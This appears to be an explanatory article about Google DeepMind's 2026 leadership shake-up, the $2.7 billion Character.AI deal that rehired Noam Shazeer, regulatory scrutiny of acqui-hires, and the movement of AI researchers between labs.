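Gemini's lead did not last. Google promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June 2026, then missed that date and another in July. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the company had failed to prioritize coding, which had become the basis of its rivals' most successful products. Brin again tried to speed up development. *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026) reported that he had urged key staff to go "all in" on Gemini. According to 凤凰网's *外媒曝谷歌AI重组内幕* (2026), a Chinese summary of Cai's reporting, he told hundreds of employees in April that DeepMind had to move faster.

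On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. He became the lab's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and he continues to run Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over daily management as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai.

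Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind shakeup* that Dean left the same day with Vinyals, Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat to found a start-up, Discovery Loop. Google is investing in the start-up. Dean and Vinyals had led Gemini's technical work, so Dean had lost less authority in 2023 than it first appeared. According to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, a Google spokesperson said the two announcements were unconnected, and the company did not blame the change on late models.

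Kruppa and Seetharaman called London a "de facto power center" in 2023 because Hassabis and many of his executives worked there. That description was fair then but is now out of date. In June 2025, Pichai gave Kavukcuoglu a second job as Google's chief AI architect, an appointment covered in Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025), and Kavukcuoglu then moved to California. DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power had been shifting to Mountain View for some time. Google disputes this, saying that Hassabis and much of the leadership remain in London and that the lab keeps its research autonomy.

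The account of Brin has held up better. Three years after the Journal's report, one engineer described Brin to Nolan as "incredibly hands-on" and said he had never seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini area. Google responded that Hassabis was often in the London office and regularly visited California. Brin's attention did not prevent burnout; the same engineer had been working 60-hour weeks for a long time.

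Some staff objected to Google's military work. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge, made after the Project Maven protests, not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter against the deal, a member of DeepMind's safety team resigned over it, and staff in London began campaigning for a union.

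Google has since released several Gemini 4 models within a few weeks, along with tools for building AI agents, according to 凤凰网's *从研究实验室到AI产品工厂，DeepMind正在改变谷歌* (2026). The new management cannot take all the credit, because Google said it had begun training Gemini 4 before Hassabis stepped aside.

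## The $2.7 billion deal that brought Noam Shazeer back

In August 2024 Google rehired Noam Shazeer, who had left in 2021 after the company refused to release his chatbot. He returned as a vice president to help lead work on Gemini. In the same deal, Google paid $2.7 billion to license the technology of Character.AI, the start-up he had run in between.

Google officially made the payment for the licence. A month later, Kruppa and Thomas (2024) reported in *Google Paid $2.7 Billion to Bring Back an AI Genius* that people inside Google widely saw Shazeer's return as the main reason. About 30 of his colleagues moved with him, which also suggests that Google was mostly buying a team. Character.AI had reason to accept the deal because it had begun to struggle.

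Alphabet's accounts for that quarter support this reading. Alphabet (2024) recorded $413 million of intangible assets from the deal, a category that includes technology licences, and $2.7 billion of goodwill. Goodwill is what a buyer pays beyond the value of the assets it can list separately, and American accounting rules include the value of a newly acquired workforce in it. So Alphabet assigned only about 13 percent of the deal's value to anything like the licensed technology. Goodwill also includes any other benefit the buyer hopes for, so the rest is not just a price for staff. The accounts also confirmed the $2.7 billion payment, which Kruppa and Thomas had reported, citing unnamed people.

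Sergey Brin played a key part in getting Shazeer back, according to International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*, a summary of the Journal's article. Brin had recently told a conference that Google had been too timid about releasing AI applications and now wanted to launch them as soon as possible. Shazeer had made more or less the same complaint about Google's timidity when he left. But Brin said this after ChatGPT had succeeded, and his remark does not show that LaMDA was fit for release in 2021.

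### How a licence-and-hire deal works

Google could have offered Shazeer a job without paying anyone else. Character.AI's investors would then have owned shares in a company that had just lost its founder, and they might have sued. A licence-and-hire deal pays the investors too, which gives them a reason to agree to it.

The buyer directly hires the people it wants. It also pays the start-up for a licence, usually a non-exclusive one, so the start-up still owns its technology and can keep using it. The start-up spends most of the fee on buying out its shareholders. Character.AI's investors were due $88 a share, about two and a half times the price in the funding round that had valued the company at $1 billion, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*. Google had also invested through convertible instruments, but it cancelled them as part of the deal, so it could say afterwards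 that it owned no part of Character.AI.

Character.AI is now a smaller company and has lost many of the people who built its underlying technology. It kept its app but stopped developing its own models and switched to freely available ones such as Meta's Llama 3.1.

Siegler, who writes the technology newsletter Spyglass, noted that such changes of plan are convenient. Once a start-up gives up on the most ambitious work, its founders have a respectable reason to leave for a company still doing it. Adept, another start-up, had decided to concentrate on agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, instead of artificial general intelligence. Its chief executive, David Luan, went to Amazon in 2024, and that December Amazon put him in joint charge of a new lab working on both agents and artificial general intelligence.

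The structure also saves time. US law requires companies to notify regulators of most mergers above a certain size and let them review the deal before completing it. The 2026 threshold is $133.9 million, and Google paid about 20 times that. The law covers purchases of a company's shares or assets, the law firm Torys explains in *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026). Buyers believe that hiring people and signing a non-exclusive licence is neither, so they don't file, and the new staff can start at once.

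### Who got the money

Most of the $2.7 billion went to shareholders in exchange for their shares, and many of them, such as the venture capital funds, were not going to work for Google. Dividing the total by 32 people (Shazeer, his co-founder Daniel De Freitas and about 30 colleagues) is therefore a poor way to estimate what a researcher costs, though it gives roughly $84 million each.

The New York Times gave a fuller breakdown, putting the total at $3 billion, with $2.5 billion for shareholders, and Shazeer's stake at 30 to 40 percent. On those figures, he received between $750 million and $1 billion for his shares, roughly in line with the "hundreds of millions" the Journal reported. That left $1.5 billion to $1.75 billion for De Freitas, the investors and any other employees with shares, including those who stayed behind. The $2.5 billion figure is fairly reliable, because the price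 of $88 a share and Bloomberg's reporting at the time both imply the same valuation.

The two newspapers' totals may differ only because they counted different things. The goodwill and intangible assets in Alphabet's accounts add up to about $3.1 billion, about $400 million more than the cash it paid. The cancelled convertible instruments could explain most of that gap. If so, the Journal was right about the cash, and the Times was close on the value of the whole deal. Character.AI would then have kept about $200 million of the cash after paying its shareholders, not the $500 million implied by the Times's figures.

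Most of Google's new employees got less than $84 million from the licence fee. That figure also leaves out any salaries and Alphabet shares Google gave them.

Christopher Manning, then director of Stanford's AI laboratory, doubted that anyone was worth so much. In a passage that Futurism quoted, he told the Journal that Shazeer was "clearly a great person in that space" but asked whether he was "20 times as good as other people".

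Shazeer is probably not that many times better than other researchers, but he would not need to be to justify the price. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on computing, and one researcher's judgement makes that spending 3 percent more productive, while the next-best candidate's would make it 2 percent more productive. The first is only one and a half times as good, but the difference is worth $100 million a year. However, nobody can measure those percentages in advance, so a company afraid of falling behind can use this argument to justify almost any price. Manning's doubt is therefore fair.

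### Is hiring a team a merger?

Microsoft had made a similar deal in March 2024. It hired almost the whole team of Inflection, a chatbot start-up, including the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, and signed a non-exclusive licence. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that this was a merger it could review. Under British law, a merger can happen when a business's activities move to another company, even if the original company still exists. In its decision on *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*, the CMA reasoned that AI technology quickly becomes obsolete unless somebody keeps developing it, so the developers are at the core of the business. Acquiring a team with the right know-how might count as a merger even if the buyer took nothing else.

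The CMA cleared the deal anyway because Inflection, the competitor Microsoft had removed, had little effect on other companies. Its chatbot, Pi, had a very small share of British users and had failed to increase or keep them. Pi's selling point was emotional intelligence, but competitors did not see that as much of a threat and could have copied many of the features Inflection was developing.

Character.AI is harder to judge by the same test. Google took a smaller part of the business than Microsoft had, and the app stayed on the market. But the app was popular, and the start-up gave up building models, so the deal may have removed a more serious competitor.

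In May 2025, *Google faces antitrust investigation over deal for AI-fueled chatbots* (Sisco, 2025) reported that the US Justice Department was examining whether Google had structured the agreement to avoid formal merger review. The investigation was at an early stage, and officials had not accused Google of wrongdoing. Google replied that it had "no ownership stake" in Character.AI, which remained a separate company. However, Alphabet lists the deal under "Business Combinations" in its accounts. This makes Google's reply less convincing, but it does not settle the legal question, because accounting rules and competition law define an acquisition differently.

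As such deals multiplied, three US senators complained to regulators about Meta's deal with Scale AI, Google's with the coding start-up Windsurf and Nvidia's with the chipmaker Groq (Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal, 2026). In January 2026 Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said the agency was starting to check whether companies were using these arrangements to get around its reviews (Bloomberg, *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says*, 2026). Commissioner Mark Meador said the FTC could examine a deal even if nobody had filed for review (Bloomberg, *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws*, 2026).

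Ferguson told MLex (2026) in June that completed deals are difficult to unwind, and that the FTC had got better at learning about deals early. Unwinding is especially hard when the main asset is people, because a court can hardly order a researcher to return to a former employer the way it can order a company to sell a factory. The FTC was still studying whether its existing powers were enough. The European Commission was encouraging member states to refer deals that fell below the usual thresholds, according to Torys.

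Regulators also disagree about what the harm is. Meador worried that companies might hire people mainly to keep them away from rivals. Ferguson thought that in such a competitive market a buyer was more likely to want the technology for its own products. Google's deal seems closer to Ferguson's description, because Google put Shazeer to work on its most important model.

### Shazeer leaves again

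On 18 June 2026, about 22 months after the deal, Shazeer announced that he was leaving for OpenAI. Within two days John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Demis Hassabis for AlphaFold, said he was going to Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*, wrote that Alphabet's shares fell more than 5 percent the following Monday. Even if Alphabet had been worth only $1 trillion, well below its actual value, a drop of that size would have erased $50 billion, more than 18 times what Google had paid Character.AI. Investors were presumably reacting both to the loss of two people and to what their departures suggested about Google's prospects.

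Neither man publicly gave a reason. Both were already rich, but OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public, which could make an employee's stake worth far more. Kahn, who had interviewed Jumper many times, doubted that money motivated him and thought he must have seen a better scientific opportunity. Current and former staff described Google DeepMind to Kahn as bureaucratic and very averse to risk, the same problems that had frustrated Shazeer during his first stint at Google. Shazeer's return had also caused friction. In 2025 he argued with colleagues on Google's internal forums about subjects including transgender identity and Gaza, according to The Information's *Google’s $2.7 Billion AI Hire Tests Company’s Speech Limits With Inflammatory Posts*.

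Google had tried to keep its best researchers by giving them stock options that vested faster. Faster vesting makes an offer more attractive, but it also lets researchers leave sooner without giving anything up. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that some researchers also want to move quickly because they expect AI systems to take over more of the work of developing new models, and they fear that their own bargaining power will not last.

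### Counting arrivals and departures

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) provides broader evidence than two famous departures in a week, which could be a coincidence. It reports an analysis by the British company Zeki Data, which used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In the spring of 2023, Google DeepMind hired about 12 of these people for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. In 2025, the ratio was 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic.

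Much of the gap between 2 and 22 reflects how fast the two labs are growing rather than how they compare as employers. According to Zeki, research and engineering staff increased by about 152 percent a year at Anthropic and 27 percent at Google DeepMind. If both labs lost 10 of every 100 employees a year, Google DeepMind would have to hire 37 to grow by 27, and Anthropic would have to hire 162 to grow by 152. Their ratios of hires to departures would be about 4 to 1 and 16 to 1, even though their employees were equally likely to quit.

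Nolan also reported that Google DeepMind had a net loss of expertise in large language models and related systems, but the number of specialists in them probably rose even though their share fell. Nolan's claim was based on the fact that these specialists made up 19.2 percent of the people who left over 12 months and only 15.6 percent of those who joined. But the lab was hiring at least twice as many people as it lost, so for every 100 departures, about 19 specialists left and at least 31 joined.

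Where people went is the better evidence of a problem. A quarter of those who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026 joined Anthropic, 21 percent went to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. A year earlier, the venture capital firm SignalFire found that almost 11 people moved from DeepMind to Anthropic for every one who moved the other way, according to Fortune (2025). Google DeepMind's share of the hiring that Zeki tracked in Europe, the Middle East and Africa also fell, from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26.

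Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, noted that the decline coincided with tighter rules on publishing research. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab was holding back some strategically sensitive papers for six months. The policy is understandable, since Google had published the transformer and watched OpenAI build on it. Unfortunately, it also restricts the freedom to publish, which researchers value and money does not easily replace. One former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google."

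None of these figures captures Shazeer's importance, and Zeki may not have counted him at all, since it left out managers and executives.

### Was it worth it?

The deal failed to keep Shazeer at Google, but it is easier to defend as a purchase of 22 months of his work. He helped lead Gemini while it caught up with its rivals and, for a while, overtook them. Google also got his colleagues and kept him from joining OpenAI until 2026.

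Alphabet earned $26.3 billion in the quarter it made the payment. At that rate it would earn about $193 billion in 22 months, so the deal would have paid for itself if it added or protected 1.4 percent of that profit. A chatbot that kept people from abandoning Google's search engine could plausibly do that.

But several leaders and thousands of other people worked on Gemini, and nobody outside Google can say how much of its recovery was due to Shazeer. Google had also lost its lead by the time he left. Kahn wrote that month that Google's best models often ranked outside the top five on leaderboards, behind models from OpenAI and Anthropic and some Chinese models. On balance, the price would have been reckless for almost anyone else but looks reasonable for a company as rich as Alphabet, mainly because such a small contribution was enough to justify it.

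### Raising money for a new lab

A well-known researcher can also attract this kind of money by founding a lab. After moving to The Information, Kruppa reported with Stephanie Palazzolo and Natasha Mascarenhas that Richard Socher, the chief executive of the AI search company You.com, was seeking $1 billion for a new AI lab. That is more than a third of what Google paid in the Character.AI deal and more than five times the $193 million Character.AI had previously raised from investors.

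Most of Google's payment went to shareholders, who could spend it as they liked, whereas a new lab's investors put their money into the company, which spends it on chips and salaries. The founder's fortune exists only on paper. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, left Google DeepMind and raised $1.1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, a London start-up now valued at $5.1 billion. If that valuation includes the new money, the investors bought about 22 percent of the company, and the other $4 billion belongs to Silver and any other shareholders. They cannot easily sell their shares, which could become worthless if the lab falls behind.

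Founders get to decide what to build, which Google employees cannot count on, but that freedom does not always keep them at their companies. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab in the summer of 2026, saying that being a co-founder was affecting her health. Soon afterwards, The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI. She was the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year.

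A lab that disappoints may still be worth something to a larger company. Character.AI was struggling when Google hired its founders, but its latest investors still made two and a half times their money. In the same month that Shazeer left Google, Nvidia hired the team behind the start-up Essential AI, including Ashish Vaswani, another author of the transformer paper, according to Axios. Investors who put $1 billion into a famous researcher's lab are therefore betting partly on its models and partly on a larger company wanting to hire its team.
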